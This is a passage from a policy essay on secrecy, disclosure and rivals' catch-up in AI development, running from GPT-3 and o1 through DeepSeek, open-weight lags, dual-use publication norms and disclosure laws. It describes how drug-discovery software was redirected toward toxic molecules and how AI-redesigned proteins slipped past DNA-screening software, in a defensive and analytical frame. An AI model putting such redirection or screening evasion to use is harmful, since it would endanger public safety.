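DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after OpenAI's paper. Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, about two years after the paper. DeepMind was already working on large language models when the paper came out, whereas Meta seems to have started late. Cottier estimates that Meta's project took 78 days and that publication followed about four months later. That would mean Meta started about seventeen months after OpenAI's paper, having waited, as France did after Hiroshima, despite proof that the technology was possible.

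Waiting made the work cheaper. By Cottier's estimates, OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, while Meta later spent about $6 million. Newer chips account for part of the saving, and by then other developers had published useful software and advice.

OpenAI and DeepMind also kept finished models secret for a time. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before the paper, and could have published four months sooner. DeepMind waited a year to publish its paper on Gopher, about nine months longer than it needed. Both seem to have delayed partly to put off wide access to a powerful model. A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held back the GPT-3 paper, but that a delay of months "doesn't really count". The same person said it was a strain to wait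 when another laboratory might publish first.

#### How much the news was worth

Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger language models by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He began by asking when people in the field would have expected such a model if OpenAI had not built it, and answered in three ways:

- The average growth in computing power used for training pointed to June 2022, 25 months after the paper.
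- The same trend, adjusted because the most ambitious models usually run well ahead of the average, pointed to July 2020, two months after it.
- A researcher who had trained large models thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about a year early.

He gave these answers weights of 30, 50 and 20 per cent, so GPT-3 came ahead of expectations by

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months.

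He then cut this estimate from eleven months to six. Interest in language models had been growing at the top laboratories since 2018, and Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that GPT-3 had impressed her as engineering but had not surprised her. Equal weights would have given thirteen months instead of eleven, and the cut to six rests on his informed judgement. He lays out his reasoning, but a reader who trusts the trend lines less than he did could reasonably end up at two months or at twelve.

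The testimony does suggest that GPT-3 had some effect. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Gopher, said that it "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind. Cottier concluded that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, and mainly lacked insight into how useful such models would be and how predictably they would improve with size. In terms of the decision model, both rivals could easily afford the cost *C* but underestimated *p* or *V*.

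He also estimated what several parts of the method were worth to the two groups that tried to copy GPT-3, Meta and EleutherAI. EleutherAI, a collective of mostly part-time volunteers, ended up with a model of 20 billion weights, about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

| What a rival learned or could have learned | Who gained | Time saved | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| That GPT-3 existed and what it could do | Google and DeepMind | 6 months | 1–18 months |
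| Training code, had OpenAI published it | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1–6 months |
| Training code, had OpenAI published it | Meta | 2 weeks | 1–6 weeks |
| A ready-made dataset and the code to prepare it | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1–10 weeks |
| Hyperparameters, which OpenAI did publish | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0–6 weeks |

In the third column, the news that GPT-3 existed helped rivals more than any part of the method did. This is the best evidence from AI for Wiener's view, but it is weaker than it looks because the rows describe different rivals and several of the intervals overlap. OpenAI had also published the design of GPT-3, so the estimates for code and data cover only what rivals still lacked. A laboratory that published only a demonstration would have hidden much more, and nobody in the study faced that situation.

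Cottier estimates that publishing the hyperparameters also cut the computing needed to copy GPT-3 by 8 per cent, or roughly $440,000, with an interval of 1 to 20 per cent. A researcher in industry told him that finding good settings takes perhaps 10 per cent of the total, while his own first guess was 35 per cent. He gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own, which produced 16 per cent, and then halved the result because a rival could have started from the settings of other published models.

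#### What held most developers back

The largest barrier to building a model like GPT-3 was computing power, and the next largest was skill in training models across hundreds or thousands of chips. Cottier estimates that a typical project spent sixteen times as much on computing as on salaries, with an interval of three to 81 times. He was 85 per cent confident that no university, small company, volunteer group or state laboratory had publicly built such a model on its own in the two years after GPT-3. EleutherAI borrowed chips from a cloud company, which did not have enough for a full-size copy.

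Knowing that GPT-3 worked and reading how OpenAI had designed it were not enough for any of these groups. They resemble the countries that could never have paid for the plants needed to make a bomb.

Developers with enough money found the skill easier to acquire over time, because other companies published their own versions of what OpenAI kept secret. OpenAI never released the software it used to spread GPT-3's training over many chips, but it could not stop Nvidia from releasing a program for the same purpose, Megatron-LM. Nvidia sells the chips, so it gains when more people train models. Meta and several other developers built on Megatron-LM. Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of tools, datasets, smaller models and scattered details leads to the spread of the model itself.

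#### Three causes that arrived together

Cottier could not separate the effects of the GPT-3 paper, the publicity around the model, and inside knowledge that reached other laboratories before either. The paper itself drew little attention. OpenAI had written it to avoid hype and published it without the usual blog post. Searches for GPT-3 stayed low for about six weeks, then rose sharply in mid-July when early users of the online service posted examples of the model writing working software. Cottier ranked publicity as the most important factor in accelerating later models, but he was very uncertain whether it changed the leading laboratories' decisions.

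OpenAI researchers published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in January 2020, four months before the company announced GPT-3. The paper showed that language models improve predictably as developers add weights, data and computing power, so a careful reader could have inferred that something like GPT-3 would work. This general finding about how to build such models may have persuaded rivals as much as the demonstration did.

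Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had published neither paper, another developer would have built a similar model or discovered the scaling laws within about six months, again with an interval of 1 to 18 months. He took this figure from his estimate of how much GPT-3 sped up rivals, so neither estimate confirms the other. His independent evidence is that no other company announced such a model until a year after GPT-3, although a year was more than enough time to build one. This suggests that most rivals started after the paper.

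### From GPT-4 to R1

OpenAI began hiding almost its whole method with GPT-4, in March 2023. According to Vice, the technical report left out the model's size and design, the chips and computing power behind it, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Anyone could see what the model did, so this was the kind of method secrecy Groves had wanted.

OpenAI did much the same with o1, which it announced on 12 September 2024. o1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, it solved 74 per cent of the problems, against 12 per cent for OpenAI's previous leading model. OpenAI said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favour whatever led to the good ones. It also said the results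 kept improving with more of this training and when the model spent longer on each problem. It did not describe the training in detail and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1, it released the finished model, R1, along with the model's weights and a paper on how it was made. R1 solved about 80 per cent of the same mathematics problems, roughly as many as the full version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December.

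#### DeepSeek's account

According to its paper, DeepSeek started from a language model it had already trained and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and the training favoured those that scored above the group's average. An experimental version trained only in this way, with no worked examples, rose from about 16 per cent to 71 per cent on the mathematics exam. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first added a few thousand worked examples, partly so that people could read its reasoning. The paper also reported that DeepSeek had tried grading each step of the reasoning and searching through a branching tree of possible steps, and that both approaches had failed. Another laboratory might have kept this information about its methods secret.

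DeepSeek's work on reasoning took longer than the four months between the releases of o1 and R1. It had published the central training technique in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper on mathematical models. News of OpenAI's project had also leaked by July 2024, when Reuters reported that the company was developing new reasoning technology under the code name Strawberry.

But o1 may still have helped. In the spring of 2024, researchers were trying several ways to make models reason. OpenAI then announced that reinforcement learning had worked and that more of it kept helping, which gave a team with a half-developed version of the same technique good reason to spend much more on it. If the announcement did help, it resembled the British hint that helped France settle on a hydrogen bomb design.

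#### The accusation of copying

In late January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to train its own. Developers call this distillation: one model is trained to imitate another's answers to a large number of questions. OpenAI did not publish the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic, another American AI company, made a similar accusation against DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, over later models.

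When *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying language model had trained on ordinary web pages, some containing text written by OpenAI's models, and so might have picked up some of those models' abilities indirectly.

Outsiders cannot settle this without both companies' records. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so a customer could copy only the answers and the summaries. That counts somewhat against the strongest version of the accusation, but answers from older models could still have helped build the language model that DeepSeek started from.

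DeepSeek's results show that distillation works. The company trained one copy of another developer's smaller model on text that R1 had helped to produce, and a second copy by reinforcement learning. The first solved about 73 per cent of the mathematics problems and the second 47 per cent. For a small developer, the output of a good reasoning model can therefore be more useful than a description of how to train one. Every customer of an AI company receives output that could be used to train a rival model. This gives method secrecy a weakness in AI that it did not have for bomb designs, since nobody could learn to build a bomb by observing explosions.

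### How far behind open models are

An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. Researchers measure how far these models lag behind closed ones by counting the months until an open model matches a score that a closed model reached first. Edwards and Emberson put this lag at four months in May 2026. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a lag of four to seven months on tasks that involve breaking into computer systems.

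In November 2024 Cottier and other researchers at Epoch AI had found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. The measurements differ, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading, but open models seem to have moved closer while leading companies were publishing less about their methods. Secrecy about methods has evidently not kept open models far behind, though they might have caught up faster if the companies had published everything.

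Secrecy also explains little of the difference between the cases. Meta took two years to copy GPT-3 even though OpenAI had published its design and settings. DeepSeek needed only four months to match o1, about which OpenAI had disclosed little beyond the general approach. Cost explains the difference better. Training GPT-3 from scratch required millions of dollars of computing, whereas DeepSeek already had a strong language model and, in the *Nature* paper, put the cost of turning it into R1 at $294,000. These comparisons cover very few models, and the developers had different aims, but they agree with the nuclear evidence that information matters most to a rival that already has the expensive parts.

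The cost of training a given AI model also falls quickly. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) reports that by May 2024 a programmer could train the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on a rented server for that price. A group that cannot afford to train a given model may need to wait only a few years, by which time the method is usually public, whereas a plutonium plant that was too expensive for a country in 1945 might still have been too expensive twenty years later.

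Published lags are measured from the day a developer releases its model. If a company has already used the model privately for seven months, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-3, a rival that catches up four months after the release is eleven months behind. The published lag can therefore shrink because leaders wait longer to release their models, even if rivals are no faster.

### Telling proof from parallel work

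Four-month gaps are what Wiener would have predicted. But two developers who never heard of each other could also finish four months apart. Suppose the useful computing power of every developer doubles every six months, counting better algorithms as well as more chips, and that a model's abilities depend only on this. If the leader has *R* times as much as a follower, the follower reaches each level later by

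lag = 6 × log₂ *R* months.

With *R* = 1.6, the lag is about four months, and it stays there as long as *R* does not change, even if the follower learns nothing from the leader. A short, steady lag therefore cannot by itself show that rivals move faster once they have proof that a capability is possible. This conclusion does not depend on the doubling time, which is invented.

Staff moves and copying could produce the same gap. Irving joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019, about when Cottier thinks GPT-3 finished training, and he said DeepMind began work on scaling up language models soon afterwards. Nothing suggests that he passed on any secrets. But a researcher who changes jobs brings a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and published records could not show whether DeepMind got that from him or reached the same view without him.

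The start dates of rival projects would show more clearly than their release dates whether a demonstration prompts rivals to act. If it does, they should approve projects and order chips soon afterward. If they work in parallel, the starts should fall before the demonstration as often as after. For example, if ten rival projects began at random times over two years, and a demonstration at the midpoint had no effect, about one project would begin in the three months after it. The chance of six or more doing so would be about one in 2,000. Six such starts would be strong evidence that the demonstration prompted rivals, unless something else, such as a new generation of chips, had arrived in the same months.

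GPT-3 is an unusually good case for trying this. If Cottier's dates are right, the model existed in secret from October 2019, the paper on scaling appeared in January 2020, the GPT-3 paper followed in late May, and publicity took off in mid-July. None of the publications could have influenced a project that DeepMind or Google approved in December 2019, though rumour or a new colleague might have. The GPT-3 paper probably influenced a project approved in June more than the publicity did, and both might have influenced one approved in August. The companies have the budget papers and chip reservations that would show the approval dates, which should have little commercial value now that the projects are old.

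Other records could help test the other explanations. Hiring dates could show whether laboratories sped up after recruiting from the leader rather than after its announcements. Comparing logs from the leader's online service with the rival's training data could reveal copying. Results that laboratories never announced would also be useful. If a rival had privately matched GPT-3 before May 2020, that would be strong evidence against the idea that it was waiting for proof that it could be done. Laboratories could deposit dated, sealed descriptions of such results with a third party, much as Breit's committee kept the original dates of the fission papers it withheld.

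Even these records would leave out developers who never started. A company that thought in 2019 that large language models were a waste of money, and still thought so after GPT-3, would have no project start date to record. Researchers would need to ask people at many companies, before and after a surprising release, what they expected to be possible and how much they would spend on it. They could do this for future models at little cost, provided they asked the first time before the announcement.

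## Publication norms for dual-use AI research

Researchers deciding whether to publish a paper have to guess who would misuse the result and who would use it to prepare a defence, before records like these exist. This problem arises with any dual-use research, meaning work that people can use for good or harm. Several times since 2022, AI researchers and companies have announced that something dangerous is possible but withheld much of their method.

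### Early calls for restraint

In February 2018 Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They suggested that AI researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it and share certain results only with organisations they trust. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 a year later, some prominent researchers called the decision futile or a publicity stunt.

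In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) tried to work out what the two sides disagreed about. Some people mainly feared misuse, while others feared that secrecy would give a few rich laboratories and countries control of the technology. They also disagreed about whether withholding a result would work if another group was likely to publish it anyway, and about how soon much more dangerous systems would arrive. Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out that even then, few researchers published everything needed to run their systems. A laboratory could choose what to release, when, and to whom, rather than publishing everything or nothing.

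They also wanted institutions to oversee these choices, so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began asking authors to discuss the possible harms of their work, but laboratories still decided for themselves what to withhold. Outsiders could not tell, for example, how much of OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4's methods was for safety and how much was for competition.

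### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a result would do more to help people cause harm or to help others prevent it. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and faster science, which might justify publishing a result that makes misuse slightly easier.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a framework for judging how much publication helps attackers. The first factor is counterfactual possession, or whether attackers would get the knowledge without publication. The second is whether they could use it. They have to notice the research and understand it, and they may also need money, equipment and other knowledge. Publication therefore matters most to people in the "Goldilocks zone", who can use a result but not discover it. Some defensive research also helps attackers,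 since the design of a detector can show them how to avoid it.

The same questions apply to defenders. A warning helps them a lot if they did not know about a weakness, but little if the technology has one misuse that everybody has already thought of. Under the framework, the benefit also depends on how many more people would work on a defence after publication, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it would be to put in place.

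How much publication helps defenders differs a great deal between fields. A software company can often fix a flaw in weeks and send the repair to its customers over the internet. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing a way to enrich uranium would be worse still, because a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

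Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often more like locks than software, because the weaknesses it exploits are often hard to patch. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, which no software update can change. Programs that detect AI-made speech or text may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security.

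"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" appeared in 2020, when the main worries were fake text and fake voices. Engineers can repair the software flaws that an AI model finds, so the paper's reasoning better supports telling people about such a model, at least after engineers have had time to make the repairs.

### Announcing a capability and releasing its method

An AI paper can contain several kinds of knowledge, each of which helps different groups. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a strong scientific insight is most useful to very capable groups that could not quite reach it themselves. Code helps less capable groups, because the most capable groups can write their own after reading the paper. Weights help groups that cannot afford to train a model.

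A bare announcement also belongs on this list. Anyone can understand a headline saying that a technology works, but it helps only groups that can find a method themselves and aren't already trying. Suppose a hundred groups, ranked from most to least capable, might misuse a technology. The following invented numbers illustrate which groups might gain.

| What the developer releases | Groups that could use it | Groups that would manage without it | Groups that gain |
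|---|---|---|---|
| News that it works | Top 10 | Top 4, already trying | 6 |
| A paper explaining how | Top 30 | Top 10 | 20 |
| Code, once the paper is out | Top 50 | Top 30 | 20 |
| Weights | Top 90 | Top 15 | 75 |

Announcing that the technology is possible helps the fewest groups, but they are among the most capable, and one hostile government could do more damage than dozens of petty criminals. Developers therefore have more reason to hide that it is possible if they worry mainly about governments, and more reason to guard the weights if they worry mainly about criminals.

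Defenders may need to know only that an attack is possible. A bank, for example, can stop accepting instructions by telephone without knowing how voice imitation works. But engineers repairing a detector need to know what got past it. In that case, the developer can give them the details and give everyone else only a general warning.

### A drug-discovery model and toxic molecules

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to look for new drugs, to speak about how someone might misuse its software. The software normally avoided toxic molecules, but Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company set it to favour them. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the software proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours,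 including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. The researchers made none of them.

They presented the work at the conference, then published a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. The Swiss laboratory that ran the conference approved the text before they submitted it. Most of the official warnings came after publication. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins lists a White House briefing in March and a talk in June to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

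The commentary left out details of the method, although reviewers could see them, and the editors and reviewers then removed more. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins writes that people emailed to ask for the molecules and that the company would never share them.

The authors could not report their result without revealing the most important part of the method, which was the idea that drug software could be made to look for toxic molecules. Because the company had also used widely available data and software, cutting the technical details probably delayed a competent specialist very little. Refusing to release the list of molecules withheld more information.

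But making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computer-aided cancer drug design, points out that the work showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but not that the new molecules were toxic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied past biological weapons programmes, told Scientific American that what looks possible in theory often fails in practice. She thought it premature to regulate such software before anyone had shown that it would help to make a weapon. If she is right, the commentary disclosed a step that was not holding attackers back.

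The emails are the only known sign that anyone wanted to misuse the work, and the senders may just have been curious. The commentary got officials' attention, as intended. Its authors admitted that they had been naive about misuse, and Ekins later recommended more ethics training. In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, Evans (2022) replied that training and good intentions were not enough, because institutions, money and politics also affect whether scientists ask how others could misuse their work. Ekins has since asked in his slides whether the commentary should have been published.

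### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft wrote a technical report showing that freely available AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that this software often failed to recognise them. Horvitz took the work to a workshop at the University of Washington. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) describes how Greg McKelvey, the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, arrived with a copy of the report and told them they probably should not distribute it.

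According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers worked in confidence for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to test and repair the software that screens DNA orders. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues made the problem public in December 2024 in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, about fourteen months after the original report. *Science* published the full study in October 2025. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the researchers had generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and that the repaired software still missed a small fraction. Nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

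*Science* rejected the paper's first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. The authors then gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, which sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Researchers who want access must say who they are, where they work and what they want it for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that can forbid them to pass the material on. Microsoft gave the organisation an endowment to fund this work. The organisation may release the material once the danger has passed.

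Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supports this sequence. The design tools were already public, so someone else could have found the gap, but a few software makers could install a fix. Only those makers needed to know what their software was missing. The secrecy also had a clear purpose and a natural end, as with the DNS flaw.

Microsoft's account doesn't mention anyone exploiting the gap before the repairs. This is only weak reassurance, because an order that got past the software would have looked like any other. DNA companies that kept their old orders could check them again with the repaired software.

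Proposals for tiered access have spread. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would have developers sort biological AI tools by risk and check users' identities before giving them access to the more dangerous ones. These checks could slow the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) suggests that a similar proposal for biological data might have restricted much of the early research on the coronavirus, including studies of how its mutations affected antibodies, which vaccine developers needed quickly.

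Reviewing research before it begins avoids some of these problems, because there is nothing to withhold yet. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested this for AI in 2019, although they thought it would be difficult for general-purpose systems, whose uses are hard to foresee. Biological models have a narrower range of uses, and *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* argues for weighing their risks and benefits early.

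### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Instead, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so they could repair their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among its partners.

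Anthropic disclosed what Claude Mythos Preview could do, but it kept the weights and did not offer the model for general use. It published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time it had done so for a model it was not selling. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists some of the model's results, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser.

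Anthropic did not fully control when news of the model came out. AI Central's *The Zero-Day Monster* reports that a misconfigured publishing system had exposed internal documents about the model in late March. Even if the company had wanted to hide the model's existence for longer, it would have failed within days.

The US government also received a warning about the model before it got access. Anthropic had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American power plants, banks and other essential services. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the agency still could not use the model. CISA got full access around June, according to Defense One (2026), but the White House had not yet given it clear instructions for using the model.

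Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the count includes flaws that may not have been fixed. But the partners needed the model itself to start this work, and a general warning that AI was getting better at hacking would not have been enough.

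OpenAI followed a similar policy with GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classified it as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI had said publicly in August that it could not rule this out. The released version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber functions.

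OpenAI was already moving toward a model like Astra before Anthropic announced Mythos. It had treated a model it released in February as "High" in cyber, one level below "Critical". Astra came about five months after the Mythos announcement, but that timing does not show that the announcement sped OpenAI up. Restricting access gave defenders some months in which fewer attackers had such a tool. It did not stop another company from building a comparable model, and neither company claimed that it would.

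### The dispute over hiding capabilities

Some people would go further and hide a dangerous capability altogether. Announcing it can attract competitors, as the announcement of GPT-3 probably did, and people who want to misuse it. After the Mythos announcement, a person familiar with the thinking of several American intelligence agencies told Defense One (2026) that the agencies wanted to secure their own code and use AI to find weaknesses in networks. Foreign agencies could draw the same conclusion from the announcement.

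People cannot defend themselves against a technology they have never heard of, and governments cannot regulate it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that openness gives outsiders some view of laboratories' projects, which they need to hold the laboratories to account. This argument is especially strong for a capability that gives its owner power. If a company could secretly break into most of the world's computers, outsiders would have to trust that neither the company nor any of its staff ever did so.

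Which side is right depends partly on how long a defence takes to develop. Suppose attackers will have a capability in eighteen months if the developer hides it, or in twelve if the developer announces it. If the developer hides it from everyone, defenders start work only when the attacks begin. If the developer tells only a few chosen defenders, they start at once but take a third longer because there are fewer of them. The table shows how many months attackers have the capability before a defence is ready.

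| What the developer does | Attackers ready | Defence takes 6 months | Defence takes 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides it from everyone | Month 18 | 6 months exposed | 15 months exposed |
| Announces it | Month 12 | None | 3 months exposed |
| Tells chosen defenders only | Month 18 | None | 2 months exposed |

Hiding the capability from everyone delays attackers the most, but it is the worst choice here. It is better than announcing the capability only when no defence is possible, because the announcement would then do nothing except bring the attacks forward by six months. This is close to the nuclear case, where knowing about the bomb did not help cities survive a nuclear attack.

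The numbers also depend on the developer being right about the defence. A developer who thinks no defence exists may not know the people who could build one, and those people can't correct the developer if the capability is hidden from them.

### Telling selected bodies first

In 2024, AI governance researchers proposed a formal version of this middle course, called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. They based it on how security researchers report software flaws. Whoever finds a dangerous capability, usually the developer or an outside tester, reports it to a coordinator, preferably in government. The coordinator decides how serious it is and, before the public finds out, passes the report to those who can act on it, such as the agency responsible for power stations or the companies that make DNA.

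Under this proposal, a developer that found a capability like Mythos's partway through training would tell the coordinator at that point, and CISA would check the finding and begin preparing. In 2026 the agency instead waited about two months after the public announcement for full access to the model. The proposal would not have solved the whole problem, since the White House also had to decide what the agency should do with it.

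Early warning works only if attackers either do not know about the capability or cannot get it. Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Assume the invented leak rate used earlier, 0.005 per person per year, and ten informed people in each organisation. Five organisations then have about an 85 per cent chance of keeping a secret for the eight months that the quicker defence takes, while fifty have about a 19 per cent chance. The protein researchers could work with a few screening companies, but Mythos affected software that almost everyone uses. Anthropic therefore had good reason to make the capability public and restrict only the model.

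Early access also gives its recipients an advantage. A large company that has it can repair its systems while a smaller competitor or a foreign hospital remains exposed. If the developer alone chooses the recipients, it decides who is safe, which is the concentration of power that worried Whittlestone and Ovadya. A government coordinator would be more accountable, but might favour its own agencies or keep a flaw secret to exploit it.

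The proposal also depends on developers reporting dangerous capabilities when doing so could delay their own products, and they have little reason to do this voluntarily. Experts don't agree on exactly which capabilities are dangerous enough to report.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Recent laws require some disclosure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply mainly to the largest developers. The EU's AI Act places its strictest requirements on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

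| Law | What the public gets | What officials get | What the developer may withhold from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments for new models | Reports of serious incidents, and summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models | Trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework | Reports of serious incidents, within 72 hours | Similar material |
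| EU, AI Act | A summary of the training data | Technical documentation, reports of serious incidents and early notice of very large models | Most of the technical documentation |

None of these laws requires a developer to publish how to build its model. California comes close to requiring openness about capabilities while allowing secrecy about methods, because a developer can't summarize a model's risks without revealing something about what it can do. The EU requires developers to tell the public less than California does but to tell officials more, including information on how they trained the model, which officials must keep confidential.

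The laws are weaker on capabilities that a company has not released. California requires the public summary when a company deploys a new model, so the company can use a model internally without telling the public. It must still regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risks from that use. This resembles coordinated disclosure, except that the law does not require the office to warn the software makers or hospitals that would need to prepare.

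In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission may therefore hear of a powerful model before the public does. But the threshold measures the amount of computation used in training, and the developer may have to give notice before it knows what the model can do.

A developer could also use the exception for public safety to remove the most alarming results from a published assessment. California requires the developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as safety or any other reason for the removal allows, and to keep the full version for five years. The public can see from these descriptions that something is missing, but a rival can also learn from them where to look, as Flerov did from the gap in the physics journals.
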